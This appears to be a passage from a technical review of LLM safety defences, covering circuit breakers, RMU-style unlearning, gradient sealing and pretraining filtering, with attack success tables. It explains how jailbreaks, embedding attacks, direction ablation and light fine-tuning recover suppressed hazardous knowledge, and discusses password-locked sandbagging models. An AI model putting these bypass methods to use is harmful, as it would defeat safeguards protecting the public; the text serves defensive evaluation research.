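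Circuit breakers act on a model's answers because answers vary less than prompts. An attacker can ask for a poison recipe inside a story, as a programming task or with a suffix attached, but the recipe contains much the same information each time. If the model represents that information similarly whatever the prompt, training on one set of harmful answers can protect against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Ordinary refusal also depends largely on the first few tokens of an answer, whereas an attack on circuit breakers has to keep the model producing harmful content for the whole answer.

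### Representation rerouting step by step

The main version of the defence, representation rerouting, needs two datasets. The circuit breaker set consists of harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored language model. The retain set consists of text that the model should process as before: ordinary conversations, prompts from XSTest and, for Llama-3, extra examples of refusals.

If a model with refusal training reads a harmful request first, its activations may be those of a model about to refuse, and circuit-breaker training would then disrupt the refusal instead of the harmful answer. Zou and colleagues therefore included harmful answers with the requests deleted, which put the model in roughly the state it would be in after a successful jailbreak.

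Training compares two copies of the model. One keeps its original weights. The other has adapters, which are small matrices added to the original weights, and training changes only these. For a text $h$ from the circuit breaker set, let $a(h)$ be the original activation and $a'(h)$ the activation in the copy with adapters. For a text $u$ from the retain set, $a(u)$ and $a'(u)$ have the same meaning. The two penalties are

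$$L_{\text{reroute}}=\max\big(0,\cos(a(h),a'(h))\big),\qquad L_{\text{retain}}=\lVert a(u)-a'(u)\rVert.$$

The first penalty is 1 when the activation for harmful text still points in its original direction, falls to 0 when it is at right angles to that direction, and stays at 0 if it turns further. The second penalty grows with any change to the activations for harmless text.

In the invented example, a successful jailbreak produced the activation (3, 1), with a content value of 3 and a refusal value of 1, which was too low to stop the answer. The activation (1, −3) is at right angles to it, because 3×1 + 1×(−3) = 0. Rerouting the first to the second cuts the content value from 3 to 1. The refusal value also falls, from 1 to −3, but the model has lost most of what it needed to answer.

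At step $t$ of $T$, the total penalty is

$$L=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_{\text{reroute}}+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. Training therefore starts by disrupting harmful activations and gives more weight to preserving the harmless ones as it goes on, until the two count equally. Zou and colleagues applied the penalties at layers 10 and 20 for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

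The circuit-breaker method builds on RMU, an unlearning technique that pushes activations towards a fixed random direction. When Zou and colleagues tried the same target for circuit breakers, training did not converge.

They also checked whether the finished model's internal activations had changed as intended. They gave Llama-3-8B the opening of a harmful answer and compared its activations with and without circuit breakers. From layer 10 onwards, the two sets diverged sharply while the model was still processing the opening.

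### Results against attacks outside the training data

The table gives attack success rates in per cent. R2D2 is the Mistral model that its developers trained against adversarial suffixes.

| Attack | Llama-3 8B | With circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
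| Adversarial suffixes | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Prefill | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Embedding attack | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 |
| Steering the activations | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |

R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breakers against suffixes, the attack it was trained on, but much worse against PAIR and prefills. Circuit breakers used no attacks in training and helped against all of them. They would be expected to help against prefills because they act on the model's answer, including the words that come after those the attacker wrote.

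With circuit breakers, Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, fell from 8.05 to 8.00. The ordinary Mistral model scored 7.60, the Mistral model with circuit breakers scored 7.53, and R2D2 scored 6.00. Over-refusal increased, with Llama-3 refusing 6.2% of 500 ordinary requests from real conversations, up from 2.2%.

Circuit breakers protect against many kinds of attack, but the protection does not automatically extend to harmful subjects missing from the training data. Zou and colleagues split their harmful examples into six categories, trained a separate model on each and tested every model on all six. Each model was robust in its own category, and its robustness in the others depended largely on how similar they were to it. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities generalised better than training on cybercrime. Developers who use circuit breakers therefore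 still need to anticipate which harms to include in training, even though they no longer need to anticipate the attacker's methods.

Another comparison suggests that the benefit comes more from monitoring the whole answer than from rerouting. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier on the same two datasets to read the activations at every token of the answer and stop the model if any token looked harmful. They set its threshold so it interfered with ordinary requests about as often as circuit breakers did. Averaged over five tests on Llama-3, attacks succeeded 32.6% of the time without a defence, 6.8% with the classifier and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attacks were not designed to deceive the classifier, though, and an attacker who knew about it might do better.

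### A better-run embedding attack

An embedding attack adds optimised vectors to the request, and its success depends on how well the attacker searches for them. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspected that the low success rates in the original test came from a poor search. In other areas of machine learning, an attacker who can change the input numbers without limit should succeed every time, so if a defence appears to survive such an attack, there is reason to check the attack.

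They made three changes: they used a search procedure less sensitive to step size, started it from a more suitable point, and sampled 20 answers per request during the search. They report doing no further tuning.

| Version of the attack | Llama-3 8B with circuit breakers | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 9.6 | 15.7 |
| Better search and starting point | 51.7 | 57.2 |
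| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100 | 100 |

The better search alone raised the success rate on Llama-3 more than fivefold. The increase in the last step came partly from a change in counting, since a request now counted as broken if any of the 20 answers was harmful. This way of counting is fair for this attack, because someone who runs the model on their own machine can sample as many answers as they like.

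The same attack also succeeded 100% of the time on Llama-2-7B chat, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, none of which had circuit breakers, so the weakness is not unique to the defence. The retest overturned the claim that circuit breakers make a model resist embedding attacks that succeed on other models.

The embedding attack result is weak evidence of what a user could do with text. Schwinn and Geisler call embedding attacks an unrealistically strong threat for closed models, and Zou and colleagues had used almost the same words when they included the attack as a stand-in for the worst case. Even an attacker with the weights does not need to defeat this defence, because the original Llama-3 can be downloaded without it. The result matters most to a developer who plans to release only the defended version of a model.

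### How many of the answers were usable

Both the original test and the retest used the HarmBench classifier to decide which answers were harmful. Answers from a model with circuit breakers are hard to classify this way, because the model may begin to comply and then lapse into nonsense.

In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) ran their own embedding attacks on the released Llama-3 model with circuit breakers. They tried six attack settings on each of 41 harmful requests and kept the most harmful answer to each. The attacks succeeded on 90% of the requests according to the HarmBench classifier, but on only 29% according to a classifier based on Souly and colleagues' rubric, which gives little credit to useless answers. For the model without circuit breakers, the figures were 100% and 90%.

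Circuit breakers prevented most of the harm by the stricter measure, even though the attack looked almost fully successful by the looser one. Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench classifier tends to score an answer by its opening, even when the rest is incoherent.

This does not show that the 100% in the retest was mostly nonsense. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 answers that the classifier had marked as harmful and disagreed with it about one, then read 20 that it had marked as harmless and found three that were harmful. Their attack also differed from the one Simko and colleagues used, and it sampled more answers. But samples of 20 are small, and a reader checking whether an answer is toxic may count it as harmful when a reader looking for usable instructions would not.

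The attack settings also affected which defence looked stronger. With one setting, the attack by Simko and colleagues succeeded on 20% of requests against a rival defence, RepBend, and on 2% against circuit breakers. With another, it succeeded on 2% against RepBend and 12% against circuit breakers.

A test can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is if the attack is weak, or weaker if the judge accepts broken answers. Researchers already knew about the first problem from image recognition, where many defences failed once others attacked them properly. Schwinn and Geisler warn that the mistake is more serious with language models, because retesting is expensive and people may already rely on the defence. Retesting took little effort in this case because Zou and colleagues had published their code and models and helped with the work.

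### Text attacks and other models

The defence has held up better against text attacks, though not evenly. Simko and colleagues tested the released Llama-3 model with circuit breakers, using the standard suffix search and a newer one that Geisler helped to develop. The standard search succeeded 2.9% of the time and the newer one 13.8%, according to the HarmBench classifier. Under a stricter classifier, the rates were 1.4% and 3.8%. Without circuit breakers, the newer search succeeded 40% of the time even under the stricter classifier.

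Chua and colleagues trained circuit breakers into two other models as a comparison for HARC, their own defence. The average harm score over four text attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.430 to 0.120 in Llama-3.1-8B but only from 0.632 to 0.509 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The Qwen model was no safer than before against DeepInception, which hides the request in layers of fiction. Over-refusal hardly changed in Llama and fell slightly in Qwen.

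Zou and colleagues tuned circuit breakers for Llama-3 and Mistral. The method may need different layers or strengths in Qwen, and a team testing a rival's method has less reason to look for them. Until someone does, the large reductions in the original paper are evidence only about the models and settings it tested.

Circuit breakers lowered the harm score of CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, only from 0.350 to 0.277 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.392 in Qwen. In Llama, they made the other three attacks much weaker. One possible reason is that CodeAttack changes the form of the answer as well as the prompt. Harmful content spread through code may not produce the same activations as it does in prose, and a training set of prose answers would then fail to cover it. If so, the assumption that harmful answers look alike regardless of the prompt is true only for attacks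 that don't change the answer's form.

Schwinn and Geisler also mention outside tests, still in progress when they wrote, in which people writing jailbreaks by hand got past the defence with simple changes to the layout of harmful text. They give no success rates.

Zou and colleagues also limited their claims to single exchanges, and Chua and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work that multi-message attacks such as Crescendo bypass even strong defences of this type. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the model often comes to represent its own replies as benign during such attacks, so its activations may no longer resemble those that training rerouted.

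### Successors and use by developers

Rerouting tells the model where harmful activations must not point, but not where they should go. Two successors specify more.

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced RepBend in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*. It pushes harmful activations as far as possible from their original positions and draws them towards one another, so that the model responds to all harmful requests in a similar way. They report cutting attack success by up to 95% with a negligible loss of ability. Other teams found larger side effects. Simko and colleagues found that the released RepBend version of Llama-3 solved 49% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 75% for the original. When Chua and colleagues trained their own versions, Llama-3.1 refused 88% of harmless XSTest prompts and Qwen-2.5 refused all of them. RepBend's training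 objective sets no limit on how far it pushes harmful activations, and Simko and colleagues note that this makes the training hard to keep in balance.

Simko and colleagues' own method adds a requirement that harmful activations end up far from harmless ones, and it compares distances instead of maximising them. If $d$ measures distance, $p$ is the average of the new harmful activations and $m$ is a fixed margin, the penalty for harmful text is

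$$\max\big(0,\;d(a'(h),p)-d(a'(h),a(h))+m\big).$$

The penalty reaches zero once the new activation is closer to the other harmful ones than to its own old position by at least $m$, which gives training a stopping point. A matching penalty keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from $p$. On Llama-3, neither suffix search ever succeeded against this version. When the researchers also trained it against an opponent that altered activations, embedding attacks obtained usable answers to 5% of requests, compared with 29% with circuit breakers. Scores on general tests stayed close to the original model's. The Mistral version was easier to attack, and training with an opponent took up to 12 hours on one processor.

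There is little public evidence that major developers use circuit breakers. In February 2025, a draft safety framework from xAI, the developer of Grok, listed them among the safeguards the company might use (xAI, 2025). xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published that August, and its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) instead list safety training, system prompts and filters. This does not prove that xAI dropped the idea, since a company can use a method without listing it.

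### Whether rerouting removes the capability

Zou and colleagues write that circuit breakers remove a model's "ability to produce harmful outputs". The training objective does not require removal in the stricter sense, which leaves nothing to unblock. Suppose a harmful activation is (3, 3), where the first number is again the content value. Changing it to (3, −3) would completely satisfy the rerouting penalty, because the two activations are at right angles (3×3 + 3×(−3) = 0), yet the content value would still be 3. Later layers might be unable to use it in such an unfamiliar combination, but an attacker who could restore the second number would recover the answer.

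Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested something close to this. They worked with models that someone had trained to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only if the prompt contained a password. Because the capability is known to be there, such models show how well a method can recover what a model hides. Their own method, grafting, takes the direction $v$ that separates the locked state from the unlocked one and sets the activation's component along it to the unlocked value $t^*$:

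$$x'=x-(x^{\top}v)\,v+t^*v.$$

Ablation is the special case in which $t^*$ is zero. In eleven models with an ordinary password lock, grafting recovered 94–101% of the accuracy lost without the password.

The researchers then added representation rerouting on top of the lock, and grafting failed, leaving the model slightly worse than with no intervention (−11%). Ablation and fine-tuning recovered 19% at most. More elaborate corrections, including one that reproduced the unlocked activations almost exactly along the locking direction, recovered 2% or less. Le and colleagues explain that the adapters act every time the model runs, so later layers disrupt whatever a fixed correction has repaired.

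With the password, however, the model's accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of the original. When Le and colleagues removed the adapters, the ordinary lock came back. They describe the capability as "gated, not destroyed".

Neither observation is surprising. Rerouting targeted the model's activations without the password, so it would not be expected to damage answers given with the password. Training leaves the original weights unchanged, so deleting the adapters restores the earlier model. The more useful result is that a capability can be fully present even when ablation, grafting and a round of fine-tuning all fail to elicit it. If Le and colleagues had not known about the password, those failures would have looked like good evidence that the capability had been removed.

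They also tested a rerouted model that another team had released. Grafting seemed to recover 89% of the lost accuracy when they scored only the model's choice of answer letter. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and its coherent answers recovered 35% of the lost accuracy. The letter score suggests that the knowledge was accessible, but the incoherent text shows that rerouting still kept much of it from being useful.

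Training on unrelated text gives stronger evidence that circuit breakers suppress knowledge without removing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breakers to block knowledge related to biological threats in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The protection quickly wore off when they trained the model further on Wikipedia articles. Models that had seen little text on the subject in pretraining did not improve with the same training, so the articles could hardly have taught the protected model the answers, and most of the blocked knowledge must have stayed in its weights.

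That seems to conflict with Le and colleagues' experiment, in which fine-tuning failed. The two teams used different models and tasks, and O'Brien and colleagues trained for up to 10,000 steps. A failed fine-tuning attempt shows only that the amount and kind of training used were not enough.

Suppression can stop a model from using dangerous information it is given, which removing knowledge cannot do. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a passage containing each answer. A model that lacks the knowledge can read the answer from the passage, but the models with circuit breakers often failed to, because rerouting disrupts the processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. None of the defences they tested held when the researchers fine-tuned the models on biology texts and then supplied the passages.

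## Unlearning applied after training

Circuit breakers leave most of a model's dangerous knowledge in the weights. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge, so that an attacker who got past the refusals would gain nothing. Much of the evidence on whether unlearning works comes from RMU, the method Zou and colleagues built on to make circuit breakers.

### WMDP and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced both RMU and the WMDP test. The test has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Before publication, experts removed questions that contained sensitive information. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions private and found that Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, scored about the same on them as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. The public questions therefore seem a fair proxy for more hazardous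 facts, though a multiple-choice score does not show whether a model could guide someone through a whole project.

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, trains a model on two sets of text. For biology, the hazardous set consists of research papers that the question writers had drawn on. The other set is ordinary text from Wikipedia. At one chosen layer, let $a$ be the original model's activation for a token and $a'$ the activation in the model under training. For hazardous tokens $h$ and ordinary tokens $g$, the penalty is

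$$L=\mathbb E_h\,\lVert a'(h)-c\,v\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb E_g\,\lVert a'(g)-a(g)\rVert^2.$$

Here $v$ is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, $c$ sets the length of the target vector, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the term for ordinary text. The penalty's term for hazardous text reaches zero when every hazardous token produces the same vector, $c\,v$. Later layers would then receive nothing that distinguishes one hazardous question from another. The other term keeps activations for ordinary text close to their original values.

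An earlier version of the method pushed activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues found that it worked because the activations became much larger and later layers could not process them, rather than because of the choice of direction.

The table shows scores before and after RMU. All are percentages except MT-Bench, the conversation test.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
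|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Guessing would score 25%, so RMU removed most of the measurable knowledge, with little loss of general ability. Performance fell more in related subjects, with Zephyr's MMLU score dropping from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology and from 65% to 45% in computer security.

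Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the model still had the knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the activations at each layer, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated suffix search on two hazardous questions, one from biology and one from cybersecurity. The search got the original Yi model to answer in under 50 steps, but the RMU version still produced only gibberish after 2,500.

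The researchers wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it had changed the weights in only three layers. They had designed it for companies that keep their models' weights private. When they trained an unlearned model further on the hazardous cybersecurity texts, its score recovered, but the model could have relearned the answers from those texts.

### Recovering the scores without teaching the answers

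In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for methods that could recover the scores but could not have taught the model anything hazardous. They used the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B and trained two more versions for comparison. They trained one with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a general unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less likely. They gave the other ordinary safety tuning, using DPO to train it to refuse questions on the same hazardous subjects.

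The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology in per cent. The original model scored 64.4.

| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Answers read from an inner layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Text placed before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Training on ten examples outside the hazardous topics | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
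| Ablating one direction per layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

Ablation restored the RMU model's entire score. The researchers computed the directions by comparing the unlearned model with the original and averaging over many texts. Such an average can hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the answers must still have been in the RMU model's weights. Training on the ten examples, which came from general biology texts that exclude the hazardous topics, recovered about nine tenths of what RMU had removed. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered completely.

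The text attack is the most direct test of whether an input can bypass unlearning. A search found text that, when placed before a question, restored about 70% of the score the RMU model had lost. The search optimised the text on six questions, but the text worked across the test. The search needed the model's weights, but anyone could use the text afterwards without them.

However, the score overstates what a user would get from that attack. Łucki and colleagues counted whichever answer letter the model gave the highest probability. When an attack restored fluent conversation, the answers were often wrong and overconfident. The texts with the highest scores did not always restore fluency. Le and colleagues found a similar gap in a rerouted model.

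Simpler prompts may not defeat RMU. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* tests eight unlearning techniques on three families of models, using prompts alone. RMU resisted these attacks, as did TAR, a method designed to resist further training. But with a third method, ELM, one change to the prompt brought the model's accuracy back to 57.3%.

NPO resisted most of the attacks better than refusal training did, and Łucki and colleagues think it may remove some knowledge. But it also lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it to 57.1%. Part of NPO's apparent robustness could therefore come from general damage to the model.

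### A trigger of its own

The results for RMU look much like those for refusal. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a 2024 post by Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai, explains why. When an RMU model processes hazardous text, it fills its residual stream with "junk" and becomes incoherent. Removing the junk mostly restores coherence and recovers much, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge. Arditi and Chughtai infer that a deeper mechanism blocks the rest. Łucki and colleagues' result makes this less certain. Ablating a separate direction at each layer recovered all the knowledge that WMDP biology measures, while ablating a single direction throughout the model raised the score only to 54.2%.

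In the invented example, the second number could measure junk instead of refusal. A hazardous question that used to produce (3, 0) would now produce (3, 300), and later layers could not use the content value of 3. If RMU had fully met its training target, the content would have disappeared too, because all hazardous text would have the same activation. But ablation only removes part of an activation, so if it restores the right answers, the information needed to find them must still have been in the activation along with the junk.

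An RMU model produces junk only for hazardous text, so it must somehow distinguish that text from the rest. Attackers can exploit this distinction, as they can with refusal. Łucki and colleagues designed their text attack to keep the hazardous question from triggering the junk. They placed the attack text before the question because RMU's noise persists once it starts. That noise also disrupts the standard suffix search, which may be why Li and colleagues' search failed. Their result is therefore better evidence that the search works poorly on RMU than that the hazardous knowledge is gone.

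The trigger differs from ordinary refusal. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes a search for a refusal direction in models from six unlearning methods. Only one model had a clean refusal direction, and removing it cut that model's refusal rate from 98% to 0%. RMU also acts earlier in the network than refusal training does. Łucki and colleagues could still read many right answers from an inner layer after refusal training, but almost none after RMU. A defender or tester who looks only at activations could therefore conclude that the knowledge is gone, even though ablation or a little training brings it back.

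Other unlearning methods that make only a small change to the weights can have a similar weakness. *Red teaming LLM unlearning* compares a model before and after LUNAR, another unlearning method, and finds that almost the whole change lies along one direction. Removing that direction restored every forgotten answer in the test set. The attack needed both versions of the weights, which an outsider would not always have.

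Training may also block only part of a capability. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model writing French but left its understanding of French intact. Someone who tested only the model's writing would wrongly conclude that it no longer knew French.

### Telling hidden knowledge from absent knowledge

Further training is one of the strongest ways to look for hidden knowledge in a model, but it can also add knowledge. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, reversed unlearning with small sets of loosely related text, such as public medical articles. Such articles might restore access to knowledge the model still has or teach it part of what it needs. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, object that some tests add substantial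 new information to the model, which undermines the conclusion that its old knowledge had survived.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that avoids this problem. They start with facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They apply unlearning to all the facts, then randomly divide them into two groups, $T$ and $V$. The attacker trains the model on the facts in $T$, and the researchers test it on those in $V$.

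Suppose unlearning has made a model unable to say when the World Health Organization was founded. Training it on the dates of other events cannot teach it that the answer is 1948. If the model then gives the right year, and does the same for most other events in $V$, the dates must still have been in its weights, and the training only undid a general tendency to withhold dates. If unlearning had removed the dates, the model would have to guess.

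Deeb and Roger define removal in the same spirit. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U(\theta)$ the weights afterwards. Unlearning has removed the answer if

$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead, the unlearned weights would not differ in any predictable way.

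They tested RMU and two other methods, mostly on Llama-3-8B. One reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text, and the other trains the model on wrong answers. The unwanted facts were dates of events, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each test used 628 facts in $T$ and 157 in $V$. They measured

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after training on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after training on }T}.$$

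The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on every set of facts from pretraining, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. On the dates, accuracy after retraining stayed high even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery, because a model that has lost all the knowledge can still guess some answers correctly. Suppose the original model scores 80% on four-option questions and the unlearned one scores 70.4%. The rate is 88%, but the unlearned model has recovered 83% of the original's advantage over guessing. Correcting for guessing doesn't change the conclusion that most of the knowledge was hidden.

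The test does not always uncover hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger also taught models invented birthdays and then tried to remove them. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%, not far above guessing. The researchers suspect that facts learned in a brief extra round of training are less deeply embedded and easier to erase. Testing an unlearning method on invented facts may therefore lead developers to overestimate how well it will work on knowledge from pretraining.

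As a control, a model that had never seen any of the birthdays was also trained on $T$. It reached at most 31.2% on $V$, so it learned almost nothing from $T$ about the remaining birthdays.

A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one. A model might hide each fact in a different way, so that recovering some of them doesn't help recover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by training a model to hide certain people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays started at 35% and quickly rose to 83%, but more elaborate hiding might go undetected. The test also works only for separate facts, because there is no obvious way to divide a skill such as programming into parts that reveal nothing about one another.

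### Tampering as a test

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), by Che and colleagues, presents attacks of this kind as a general method of evaluation. In a tampering attack, the attacker changes the model's activations or weights instead of its input. This is useful for testing even a model that outsiders can reach only through text. Nobody can try every prompt, so a model that resists a hundred jailbreaks may still fail on the next one. If a small change to the weights restores a capability, the tester knows that the model still has it and that a future prompt could elicit it.

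An earlier version of the work tested eight techniques for removing capabilities, including RMU. According to Łucki and colleagues, all eight were vulnerable to different degrees. The 2025 paper adds that even defences designed to withstand tampering "can be easily undone". Deeb and Roger had found the same with RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text to make further training harder. After searching extensively for good training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by training the original model.

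In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude from this literature that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning, and that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

### Passing on only what the model shows

If suppression leaves knowledge in the weights, one option is to replace those weights through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. If the teacher's outputs never contain the dangerous knowledge, the student has little chance to learn it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses this idea in a method called UNDO. The method first suppresses the unwanted capability in a model, then damages a copy's weights with random noise, and finally repairs the copy by training it to imitate the suppressed model.

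The attacker in these tests had the weights and trained the model to relearn the capability. UNDO resisted relearning better than the other methods at every attack strength tested. According to Rathi and Radford, the same work also showed that a new model that learns from an unlearned teacher can match one trained only on harmless data.

This is better evidence of removal than a low test score, because the method explains why the knowledge would be missing. The protection is still limited, because an attacker who has the hazardous texts can teach them to any model that can learn, and a copy that keeps part of its original weights might keep some of the knowledge. Distillation also takes far more compute than RMU, though the extra compute is small for a developer who already plans to distil a model into one that is cheaper to run.

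### Gradient sealing

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method intended to make relearning itself harder. The method builds on the fact that training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the training penalty. Each gate inside the MLP steps applies a curve $\phi$ to an input $u$, and the gradient for the gate's weights includes the factor $\phi'(u)$, the slope of that curve. When $u$ is very negative, the curve is almost flat, so training barely changes the gate's weights.

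The researchers train a disposable copy of the model on hazardous text and note which gates become more active. In the original model, they then push the inputs to those gates down into the flat part of the activation curve, while suppressing hazardous answers and preserving ordinary ones.

They tested the method on Zephyr-7B against an attacker who had the weights and trained on hazardous documents that the defenders had not used. After 125 training steps, accuracy in per cent was:

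| Defence | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 43.8 |
| RMU | 34.8 | 32.5 |
| NPO | 36.4 | 31.1 |
| Gradient sealing | 34.1 | 30.2 |

Sealing outperformed RMU by less than one percentage point in biology and just over two in cybersecurity, and each figure comes from a single run. The attack also appears to have been weak. It left RMU at 34.8%, while Łucki and colleagues brought an RMU version of the same model back to 61.6% with ten examples that contained nothing hazardous. The two teams used different RMU models and settings, so their results are not directly comparable, but the weaker attack still cannot show that sealing would resist a stronger one.

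In a separate experiment, the attacker tried to teach the models new facts about invented authors, and the researchers measured how much of this material the models could then reproduce. When the defender had prepared with different facts about the same authors, sealing gave the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, no protection by the fifth pass through the attacker's data. It scored 92.9%, compared with 90.9% without a defence. The score fell to 45.1% when the defender had prepared with the attacker's exact facts, but a real defender would rarely know these in advance.

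Training on the attacker's data also removes most of the seal. In Qwen3.5-2B, the selected gates were in the flat part of the curve about 3.3% of the time at release, up from 0.4% in the original model. After ten passes through that data, this fell to 0.6%.

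## Keeping dangerous knowledge out during pretraining

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after pretraining. A developer can also remove dangerous text from the data before pretraining, so the model never learns from it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls this an intuitive countermeasure because models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining.

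If filtering succeeds, premise 1 is false for the filtered knowledge, because there is no harmful capability for safety tuning to leave in place. In a model that never learned the subject, the harmful request in the invented example might produce (0.5, 4) instead of (3, 4). An attacker can still lower the second number, the refusal value, but the model would still have almost no content to provide.

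### Filtering 400 million documents

*Deep Ignorance* mainly tested filtering, though it also tested circuit breakers. O'Brien and colleagues had over 400 million documents to screen, so they began with a keyword check that took little computing. They had used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology, which gave a blocklist of about 6,000 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main corpus, passed without further screening. A small classifier then checked whether each remaining document was actually about a hazardous subject. The screening added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

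O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. Their stricter filter didn't use the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the main corpus. A weaker version used the classifier in the last stage of training, where the text is more specialised, and so removed 5.0% of the documents there instead of 9.4%.

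Much of the removed text was harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the filter caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on tests unrelated to biology.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with modified versions of the WMDP biology questions. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, well above guessing, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer.

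The filtered models did no better than guessing on the version of the test that didn't show answer options. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but slightly above models with circuit breakers. Suppressing a model's knowledge can therefore lower its score more than filtering that knowledge out of its training data.

### Drawing out knowledge and teaching it

Claims that a filtered model is "robust" often conflate whether an input can draw out knowledge the model lacks with whether someone who has the weights can teach the model that knowledge.

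A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the model can use only the information in its weights and the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tried two text attacks. One put 16 example questions and answers in the prompt, and the other used text found by an automated search. The filtered models resisted both fairly well, especially when the prompt left out the answer options. Compared with filtering, circuit breakers did better against the examples but worse against the searched text.

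An attack on the activations raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but not their scores when the options were hidden. If the attack had recovered the missing facts, scores should have risen in both cases. The researchers suspect it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. They had given the models no chat or refusal training, so these tests measure whether the knowledge is available, not whether an attack gets past a refusal.

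An input can still supply the knowledge that filtering removed. When O'Brien and colleagues included passages with that knowledge in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, while models with circuit breakers often failed to. Combining the two defences helped against these passages and also made models more resistant to the example prompts than filtering alone did.

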